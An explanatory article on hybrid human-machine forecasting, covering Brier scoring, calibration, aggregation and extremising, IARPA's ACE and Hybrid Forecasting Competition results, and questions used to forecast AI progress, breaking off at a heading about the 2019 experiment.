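# What hybrid human-machine forecasting experiments teach about forecasting AI progress

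## Scores, crowds and the three jobs a machine can do in forecasting

A hybrid forecast draws on both human judgement and a machine's own prediction. For instance, a person may look at a statistical model's estimate before settling on a number, or a formula may average the person's number with the model's. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to future events and an organiser later scores those probabilities against the outcomes. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known of them, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme of 2011 to 2015.

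Forecasting tournaments require numerical forecasts because verbal ones are ambiguous. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean a higher probability.

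A tournament question has a precise wording, a deadline and a resolution rule, which fixes in advance how the organiser will decide the answer. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of ACE, when the researchers' volunteers forecast 199 outcomes. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The researchers averaged each person's score over days as well as questions, so being right early improved the score.

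The resolution rule can be longer than the question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a rule from a later IARPA tournament, for a question about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The rule specified the famine-warning database that would supply the figure, the columns to read, and the hours each week when the organisers would check it.

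### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a method of grading rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to game it. For each possible outcome, the score squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. It adds up these squares for each question, then averages the totals over all the questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible.

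Many recent projects use a shorter version of Brier's score for yes-or-no questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of AI forecasters, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the probability given to "yes" and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This version runs from 0 to 1 and is half of Brier's original.

| Probability given to "yes" | 0-to-1 score if it happens | 0-to-1 score if it does not | 0-to-2 score if it happens | 0-to-2 score if it does not |
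|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Even specialists mix the two up. In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues score a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power in Syria. They write out the 0-to-2 sum but give the results as 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he fell, which are the 0-to-1 values. The 0-to-2 values are 0.32 and 0.72. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which version each one used.

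The squaring is what makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and states f. On the 0-to-1 version the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when, as here, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Simpler schemes lack this property. If forecasters earned points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, the same person would expect 0.58 points for forecasting 70% and 0.70 for 100%, so exaggerating would pay off. Under Brier's score, forecasters who give only zeros and ones without the skill to justify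 them should expect worse scores.

Prizes can distort the probabilities that forecasters report. In *Who has the best probabilities*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a football prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York with a few games to go, and switching to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Forecasters in second or third place are tempted to gamble on extreme forecasts instead. ACE volunteers on Mellers's team had less reason to do either because they received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, though leader boards still offered some recognition.

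Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is one minus the square root of the 0-to-1 Brier score, expressed as a percentage. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, and always forecasting 50% scores 50%. ForecastBench now ranks its entrants by this index. It preserves the order of any two average Brier scores but is not strictly proper, as the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged after a reader objected. On a single question, the index equals the probability given to the actual outcome, and scoring forecasts this way pushes people to exaggerate.

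### Calibration and base rates

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave a chance below 20%. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they gave high probabilities.

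A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another, by always stating the base rate, which is how often an event happens in some class of similar cases. Brier gives an example with ten forecasts, where it rained three times. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19.

MacKay separates these ingredients with a standard decomposition. With f now standing for the overall frequency of "yes", and lower scores better, the 0-to-1 version is

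Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration.

The first term is the score of someone who always states the true base rate. Resolution is larger when the forecaster sorts events into groups whose events happen at different rates. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and how often its events happened. A machine aid might therefore help by correcting probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough, by supplying information that separates likely events from unlikely ones, or both.

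Finding a base rate takes judgement about which cases are similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes in 2000. (Superforecasters are people with a proven record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments.) Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by the time of the interview, which is a rate of one every 25 years if you count from 2000. Mayland rejected that rate because the problems were on average about a century old, counting from when they were first posed, which implied much slower progress.

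### Why the average of a crowd does well

Suppose Ann gives 60% and Ben gives 90% to an event that happens. On the 0-to-1 scale they score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. Something like this happens on every question, because

score of the average forecast = mean of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts.

The variance here is 0.0225. Variance can't be negative, so the average forecast scores at least as well as the members do on average, and better whenever they disagree. MacKay derives this inequality from the curved shape of proper scores.

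That doesn't guarantee that the average forecast will beat most members on any one question, and here Ben did better than the average. But on the next question Ann may say 90% and Ben 60%. If that event happens too, each of them has a mean score of 0.085, and the average forecast has a better score of 0.0625. Over a long tournament, most members of a large crowd are closer than the crowd on some questions and further off on others, but do worse in total. A few very good forecasters may stay ahead. Mellers and colleagues give the statistical argument that independent forecasts have uncorrelated errors, which should balance out in the aggregate. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares because they have read the same misleading article.

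### When questions differ in difficulty

How much skill a Brier score of 0.09 shows depends on the question. In a town where it rains one day in ten, anyone can get 0.09 by forecasting a 10% chance of rain every day. Where it rains every other day, always forecasting 50% gets 0.25, and a score of 0.15 takes real skill. People who choose their own questions can therefore look better by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, describes the usual remedy, which is to standardise each score by subtracting the mean score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the standard deviation. Forecasters then get credit for doing better than others did on the same question.

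The questions organisers select also affect difficulty. ACE's organisers picked ones for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The same people would get lower scores on a set full of near-certainties.

Standardising is no use when two groups have answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench handles this by estimating how hard each question is. The formula, as set out in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is

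adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + mean difficulty.

If the mean difficulty is 0.15, a raw score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.30 becomes 0.05 after adjustment, and a raw score of 0.08 on a question of difficulty 0.05 becomes 0.18. The adjustment reverses the two forecasters' ranking.

The comparison between superforecasters and AI systems depends heavily on those estimates. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters on the leaderboard answered their questions in mid-2024 and that AI systems now answer different ones. MacKay goes further and argues that scores from different sets of events cannot be compared fairly. That claim seems too strong to justify ignoring adjusted scores, which are surely better than raw ones for this comparison. But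 a narrow lead is weaker evidence when the two groups answered different questions than when they answered the same ones.

### Combining, advising and forecasting alone

A machine can do three jobs in a tournament. It can combine human forecasts, advise a human forecaster, or forecast alone.

A combining machine is a formula that turns many people's probabilities into one. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won ACE, discounted older forecasts, weighted forecasters by their past accuracy and effort, and then usually moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, a step known as extremising. The result is still a human forecast, since every probability in the formula came from a person. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* treats algorithms as essential in this role even for world politics, where the data are hard to quantify and people do most of the forecasting.

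An advising machine shows forecasters a chart of past data, a model's prediction or, more recently, a language model's written advice before they answer. The Nairobi question suits this well because a time-series model can predict a price from its past values, and the forecaster can then decide how far to trust the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues found a clear series of this kind behind about 45% of their tournament's questions, but questions about resignations and elections mostly lack one. Their system, SAGE, also included the models' predictions when it combined the forecasts, so a model could influence the final forecast both directly and through the people who saw its prediction.

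A machine can forecast alone, as in ForecastBench, where entrants have 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Karger and colleagues ask only about future events, because a language model's training data may contain the answers to questions about past ones.

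Each job has its own test of success. A combining formula should beat the plain average of the same forecasts. A machine that advises people should make them more accurate than similar people working without it, which is best tested by assigning the aid at random. Even if it does, the advised forecasters may still be less accurate than the machine, in which case the organiser would do better to use the machine's forecast alone. For a machine that forecasts without people, the demanding comparison is with the best human forecasters on the same questions.

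### What there is to forecast about AI

Forecasts of AI progress also use questions with a set wording, deadline and resolution rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 AI scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters.

Some questions about AI progress concern benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question about the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The research organisation METR publishes this figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Such questions have numerical answers that are known soon.

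Milestone dates are harder to determine. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, almost entirely because of the wait. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI and checked at every step by a computer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) discusses the announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider formal verification sufficient and that mathematicians must also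 understand the proof. Under the two-year rule, the question cannot resolve "yes" before late 2028. Mayland's 2% is therefore on course for a nearly perfect score, even though AI has already done what most readers would take the question to be about.

A different resolution rule can turn the same milestone into a different forecasting question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that a mathematician helped steer may never count.

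Questions about effects on society depend on statistics that somebody has to collect. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030, and offered a baseline of 0.27% for the last quarter of 2024. Mayland forecast about 2.2% and 17.3%, which match the baseline doubling every year. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland also checked whether companies other than Waymo, the source of the baseline, would publish comparable figures.

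Risk questions fit the format worst. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. If no such event occurs, the organisers can't score anyone until 2051, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of whose probabilities were better.

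## 2011 to 2015: training, teams and aggregation formulas

In June 2010 IARPA invited research teams to compete in ACE. Its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), explains that intelligence agencies have to rely on human judgement because many events that matter to national security leave too little data for a statistical forecast. It adds that mathematical combinations of many independent judgements had proved more accurate than single experts or groups that deliberate. The plain average was hard to improve on, but recent research suggested that data about the forecasters might make it possible. IARPA wanted each team to beat the plain average of a separate, government-recruited crowd by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third.

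Five university-based teams entered the tournament, which began in September 2011. IARPA sent them all the same questions, about 100 a year, and scored each team on one combined forecast per question for every day the question stayed open. Each team recruited its own volunteers and decided how to train and organise them. The contest between teams is therefore weak evidence about methods, because the winner may have won by attracting better volunteers.

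The Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock designed, ran experiments on its own volunteers. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of training with three ways of working. Volunteers worked alone, worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or worked in teams of up to 25. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets. In the second year, the project kept the conditions that had done best and added elite teams. The average Brier scores below are from that year, use the 0-to-2 scale, and cover questions that stayed open at least a month.

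| Condition in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week untrained people working alone did little better than the 0.50 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

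### Training

The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught volunteers to look for base rates in comparable cases, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence. An alternative module on scenarios taught them to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting too much change.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) covers the training across all four years of the tournament. Among people working alone, those with probability training had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% lower than those without it. These figures include only the 213 to 399 people a year who answered more than 30 questions. Filtering people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and trained volunteers did attempt fewer questions in the first year. But Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit in the full sample, so only the size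 of the effect is in doubt. The scenario module was as good as probability training in the filtered sample but slightly worse in the full one.

Chang and colleagues also tried to find out which lessons mattered. In the fourth year, trained volunteers submitted 6,714 explanations and could tick the principles behind each one. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when their explanations used base rates. Statistical models had a weaker association with accuracy, and the principles about political actors and institutions showed no benefit. Volunteers chose which principles to apply, so the result for base rates may partly reflect better forecasters or easier questions.

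The effect of an hour or less of training is more striking because a year of earlier participation brought no significant improvement. Practice within a year did seem to help, since people who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. In the first year, training led people to revise more.

### Teams

Team members discussed questions on a website and then each submitted a separate forecast, without having to agree. They shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's arguments. Members who commented more tended to be somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2 in both years).

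Seeing the crowd's forecasts gave part of the benefit of working in a team. In the first year, among volunteers with probability training, the scores for the middle two weeks were 0.36 for those working alone, 0.34 for those who could also see the crowd's forecasts and 0.30 for those in teams. The teams' extra gain may not all come from sharing information, because they were also taught how to hold each other to high standards of evidence, and the experiment did not test that instruction separately.

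Teams helped throughout the time a question was open, but proportionally most near the end. Among untrained volunteers in the second year, team members scored about 17% better than people working alone during a question's first week and 38% better during its last. One possible reason is that team members had more news to share by then. The benefits of training and teamwork also overlapped. People who had neither did much worse than everyone else, and by the last week training made no difference to the average score in teams.

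Discussion couldn't help forecasters anticipate an event that nobody had information about. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011, though its rules counted any such lethal confrontation. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores, so the teams were penalized for being slightly more confident that nothing would happen.

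### Superforecasters

After the first year the project took the five best performers from each of its twelve conditions, about the top 2%, called these 60 people superforecasters and placed them in five elite teams. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. If their first-year success had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they resisted that fall two years running.

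The superforecasters also worked much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61. Mellers and colleagues argue that putting top performers together made them better still. The experiment can't show this because the project didn't keep a comparable group of top performers in ordinary teams.

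Later data suggest that most of the elite teams' advantage came from the forecasters themselves. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed the fourth year, when 122 elite forecasters traded individually in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. Most had qualified by trading in the previous year's markets and had no recent experience of elite teams. Their market's Brier score was 20% lower than that of a market with 404 ordinary traders. Elite teams had only a slightly larger advantage over ordinary teams, at 23%.

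### From many forecasts to one

Atanasov and colleagues describe the formula the project used in its fourth year to combine forecasts. The project had fitted the formula's settings to the previous three years.

The formula first discards old forecasts. Most volunteers revised rarely, and their early forecasts went stale. When people stated 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. For ordinary teams the formula kept roughly the newest 20% of forecasts on each question. For elite teams it kept 73%, presumably because they updated so often. (One could instead model how each person's belief moves between updates, as Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) did in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*.)

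The aggregation formula weighted each forecaster mainly by past accuracy. In ordinary teams, the most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Frequent updating, time spent on the site and high scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge also raised a forecaster's weight, but by less.

The formula takes the weighted average, p, and finally extremises it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 75% is odds of 3. Extremising multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number a:

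log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the same as

q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Here q is the final forecast. The forecast stays the same if a is 1 and moves away from 50% if a is greater than 1, unless it is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* traces this equation to Karmarkar (1978). The Good Judgment Project used a = 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones.

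Suppose four people have forecast whether a president will leave office by December. One said 40% several months ago. The other three said 60%, 70% and 80% this week, and the person who said 80% has the best record and gets double weight. The scores in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Step | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all four | 62.5% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
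| Discard the old forecast | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Double the best forecaster's weight | 72.5% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Extremise with a = 1.5 | 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

The last step converts 72.5% to log-odds of 0.97, multiplies that by 1.5 to get 1.45, and converts the result back to 81%. The final forecast is higher than any of the four people's forecasts, which no average could be. This adjustment is risky because it improves the expected score only if events like this one happen more than about 77% of the time.

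*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a variant that averages the log-odds of the forecasts instead of the probabilities. In this example it would give 82%. In the fourth year the two versions scored almost the same for the elite teams, at 0.157 and 0.156.

Who made the forecasts mattered more than the formula used to combine them. Atanasov and colleagues found that a plain average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 15% better than the full formula applied to ordinary teams' forecasts. Based on their reported scores, the full formula improved on the elite teams' plain average by only about 10%, too small a gain to have met even IARPA's first-year target.

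### Why extremising helps, and when it doesn't

The project made the volunteers' combined forecast more extreme, even though the calibration curves in Mellers and colleagues' experiment showed that the volunteers were somewhat overconfident. This can make sense because an average of overconfident forecasts can itself be underconfident. If half a crowd says 95% and the other half says 45%, for example, the average is a moderate 70%.

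*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts are too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. When the evidence supports 95%, a careless forecaster can be at most five points too high but may be forty points too low, so random errors pull the average down. Taking the median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

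The other cause affects all of these methods. People who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts nearer the middle. Together they may have seen far more of it, but averaging their forecasts preserves each person's caution.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of two experts forecasting tomorrow's flip of a coin with unknown bias. Before any flips, every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each expert has seen one earlier flip come up heads, and so forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4, by Laplace's rule of succession. Their average is still 2/3, but extremising with a ≈ 1.58 raises it to 3/4. If they saw the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence between them, so 2/3 is already right and extremising makes the forecast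 worse.

How far to extremise therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The organiser can't tell this from the probabilities alone, since both versions of the example produce two forecasts of 2/3. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves more generally that when forecasts differ, no weighted average of them can be the forecast of someone who uses a body of information correctly, even if each individual forecast is. Averages can therefore be improved, but the proof doesn't give the value of *a* for a particular crowd.

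The Good Judgment Project's settings fit this explanation. Members of elite teams discussed questions intensively, so they probably had more information in common, and each probably knew more to begin with. Both differences should reduce the extremising their average needs, and the fitted value was lower. Extremising also magnifies any bias the whole crowd shares.

The project's formula moves a forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a later paper on aggregation, notes that it is more precise to move the forecast away from the prior probability. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and several people each find a different warning sign, so their average forecast rises to 20%. The project's formula with a = 1.5 would cut this to 11%, even though the warning signs make the event more likely. Multiplying the forecast's distance from the base rate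 in log-odds by 1.5 would raise it to 35%. The two methods agree only when the prior is 50%, which is a poor assumption for rare events.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the practical objection that extremising requires the analyst to choose an extra number, *a*. Anyone who picks *a* after seeing the outcomes can make a formula look better than it would have been in use. The Good Judgment Project avoided this by fitting its settings to earlier years. That works only if next year's questions and forecasters resemble last year's, and it can't be done for a new crowd with no record.

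### Markets against polls

A prediction market combines beliefs through trading. In the project's markets, which used play money, a contract paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of $30 meant a forecast of about 30%. Traders who thought the price was wrong could profit by moving it. In the project's other method, which it called a prediction poll, volunteers stated probabilities and a formula combined them.

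*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compares prediction markets with polls over two years and 261 events, with more than 2,400 participants randomly assigned to one or the other. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But team polls beat the market when the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters, then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

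The markets in that comparison needed a buyer and a seller to agree on a price, which is difficult when few people are trading. The project later tried markets with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Its price for "yes" is

100 × exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b)) dollars,

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares traded so far and b sets how slowly the price moves. With the project's setting of b = 250, someone who bought 100 "yes" shares in a new market would raise the price from $50 to $59.87. In a randomised test in the third year, Atanasov and colleagues found these markets more accurate than the older kind, especially on questions with little trading.

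The polls' lead shrank with the new markets. In the fourth year, ordinary teams scored 0.203 and ordinary markets 0.215, while elite teams scored 0.156 and elite markets 0.173. Neither gap was statistically significant. Some of the polls' earlier lead probably came from the older market design, which performed worst when a question had just opened and few people had traded.

Market prices also didn't reflect everything traders knew. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders to state a probability before each order, then aggregated those probabilities using a formula like the one for polls. Combining the result with the market price gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone.

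### Less noise, less bias or more information

Training, teams and selection all made forecasts more accurate, but they might have done so in different ways. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the tournament data to separate the effects of less bias, more information and less noise. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts differ between events that happen and events that don't. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone reads the same evidence as 60% one day and 70% the next. Across all three interventions, less noise was the main and most consistent source of improvement. This was unexpected, since the project had designed its training largely to correct biases.

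Like training, averaging removes noise, so a large crowd may gain less from training than its individual members do. But averaging can't supply information that nobody in the crowd has. In the fourth year, the combined forecasts of elite and ordinary teams were about equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.009 and 0.008. The elite teams won because they were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.44 on that measure to the ordinary teams' 0.37. The formula could correct an ordinary crowd's confidence, but the crowd still knew less than the superforecasters.

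Algorithms beat human judgement in many fields, but *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly". Good data are scarce, and it is often unclear which past events belong in the reference class. An aggregation formula avoids both problems because its inputs are probabilities from people who have already chosen the comparisons and weighed the evidence. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock doubt that algorithms will take over geopolitical forecasting soon, and don't think they should, but expect forecasts to become much more accurate when algorithms help people make them.

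## 2017 to 2019: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next tournament added machines that made their own predictions. In *HFC Proposers' Day*, a briefing for research teams considering entry, Goldstein (2016) noted that existing systems mostly relied on either people or machines, and that little research had gone into combining the two. Some combinations had already shown promise. Averaging opinion polls, economic models and expert predictions had cut the error in forecasts of US presidential votes by about 40% compared with using a typical one of these alone. Chess players with computer assistance had won 53 of 95 games against chess programs.

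Goldstein, who managed the programme, excluded ACE-style formulas for combining human forecasts unless they also drew on machine data. He also excluded machines forecasting alone, because intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved. The plan called for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. Teams couldn't put a large crowd on every question, so they would have to decide where human effort mattered most and leave the rest to machines. IARPA would compare each system with a control crowd that worked without machines, using a formula like ACE's to combine the crowd's forecasts. The goal was to "substantially exceed" the accuracy of ACE's best methods.

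The Hybrid Forecasting Competition began in 2017 and held trials in 2018 and 2019. Most of the published evidence concerns SAGE, which the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute developed with several partners.

### The models

SAGE relied mainly on time-series models. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, give the example of a question about whether Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would close below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750 inclusive, or above 21,750 on 11 January 2019. SAGE's software matched the wording of such a question to a data series, downloaded the series, fitted a model and converted the model's prediction into a probability for each answer.

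The model that SAGE used most was ARIMA, which stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. A simple version predicts the next change in a series from the last change and the last error:

next change = c + φ × last change + θ × last error.

The last error is the last change minus the change the model had predicted. Suppose a price rose by 4 last month when the model had predicted a rise of 2, so the error was 2. If c is 0, φ is 0.5 and θ is 0.25, the model predicts a rise of 2.5 this month. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) describe the automatic version they built for SAGE. An algorithm selects how many past changes and errors to include, and whether to model the values, the changes, or the changes in the changes.

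Exponential smoothing is simpler still. It keeps a running level and updates it whenever a new value arrives:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level.

If α is 0.3, the latest value counts for 30% of the level, the one before it for 21% and the one before that for about 15%. The basic version uses the current level as the forecast, and fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

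Either model gives a central prediction and a spread around it, which are used to calculate the probability of each answer. If a model had predicted 21,000 for the Nikkei with a standard deviation of 500, and its errors followed a bell curve, the three answers would get 18%, 75% and 7%.

Missing by two ranges is worse than missing by one, so the competition used a modified Brier score for ordered answers like these. It splits the answers at each cut-off, scores each split as a yes-or-no question and averages the results. Suppose the Nikkei had closed below 20,550 after that forecast. The ordinary score on the 0-to-2 scale would be 1.24, even if the forecaster had swapped the 75% and the 7%. The modified score would be 0.68 for the original forecast and 1.23 for the swapped one.

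The SAGE team considered 28 models. The best, PHE2, just averaged the forecasts from ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Benjamin and colleagues report that it slightly outperformed a method that had come second in the M4 competition, a large contest for time-series models, and clearly outperformed a recurrent neural network. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a later reanalysis of data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, also treats PHE2 as the best model.

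The competition's conditions favoured simple models. Complex models have more settings to estimate, and few questions resolved in the first several months, so the team had little data for estimating them. New data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before people could start forecasting, and the rules didn't let the team tune a model by hand for a particular question. Accuracy also varied so much between questions that a narrow lead among 28 candidates may have been luck. A team with years of data on one subject and time to study it might well do better with a more complex model.

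### The first trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018. SAGE's forecasters were to see no chart, a chart of past data, or a chart with an ARIMA prediction. Volunteers were less active than expected, so from May the organisers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks. CloudResearch's *The largest longitudinal online research project* reports that the first part of the project needed 2,000 people to forecast for two to three hours a week over 16 weeks.

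The organisers put paid workers in the group without charts and the group with predictions, but only volunteers in the chart-only group. This made a direct comparison of the groups unreliable, so Beger and Ward report results for volunteers and paid workers separately. The average Brier scores below are for the 49 questions that had both a data series and a machine forecast.

| Forecaster | No chart | Chart only | Chart and prediction |
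|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers | 0.39 | none assigned | 0.38 |
| Machine alone | | | 0.39 |

On the questions it answered, the machine was no better than the paid workers and clearly worse than the volunteers. Its score of 0.39 (lower is better) isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 0.32 and the paid workers' 0.43, because their scores cover all 156 questions, while the machine made no forecasts on the 107 that lacked suitable data or a working model.

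Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart improved a person's forecasts and seeing a prediction worsened them, but both effects were tiny. All the factors in their analysis together explained about 1% of the variation in scores. There is also good reason to doubt that the charts caused the chart-only group's success, because that group also did best on questions with no data, where all the volunteers saw the same thing. It scored 0.26 on those questions, compared with 0.31 for the no-chart group and 0.38 for the prediction group. Beger and Ward suggest that seeing charts on other questions may have taught people to think about base rates, but the group may simply have contained better forecasters.

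Volunteers didn't follow the machine's predictions much, even when they were accurate. On the ten questions where the machine did best, its scores were 55% better than the average for all groups. Volunteers who could see its predictions scored 24% worse than that average, while volunteers who saw no charts scored 13% better.

The machine did better on some questions that counted events. It scored 0.36 on questions about killings by Boko Haram in Nigeria, against 0.50 for paid workers and 0.65 for volunteers. It also led on hacking incidents and some questions about political violence. To get a useful history for these questions, a person had to download records of individual events and add them up, which the machine did automatically. Volunteers did far better on the food price index, at 0.12 against the machine's 0.39. For monthly figures like this, people could use news from the current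 month, while the machine had no new data until the next release. Each of these comparisons rests on only a few questions.

### The 2019 experiment

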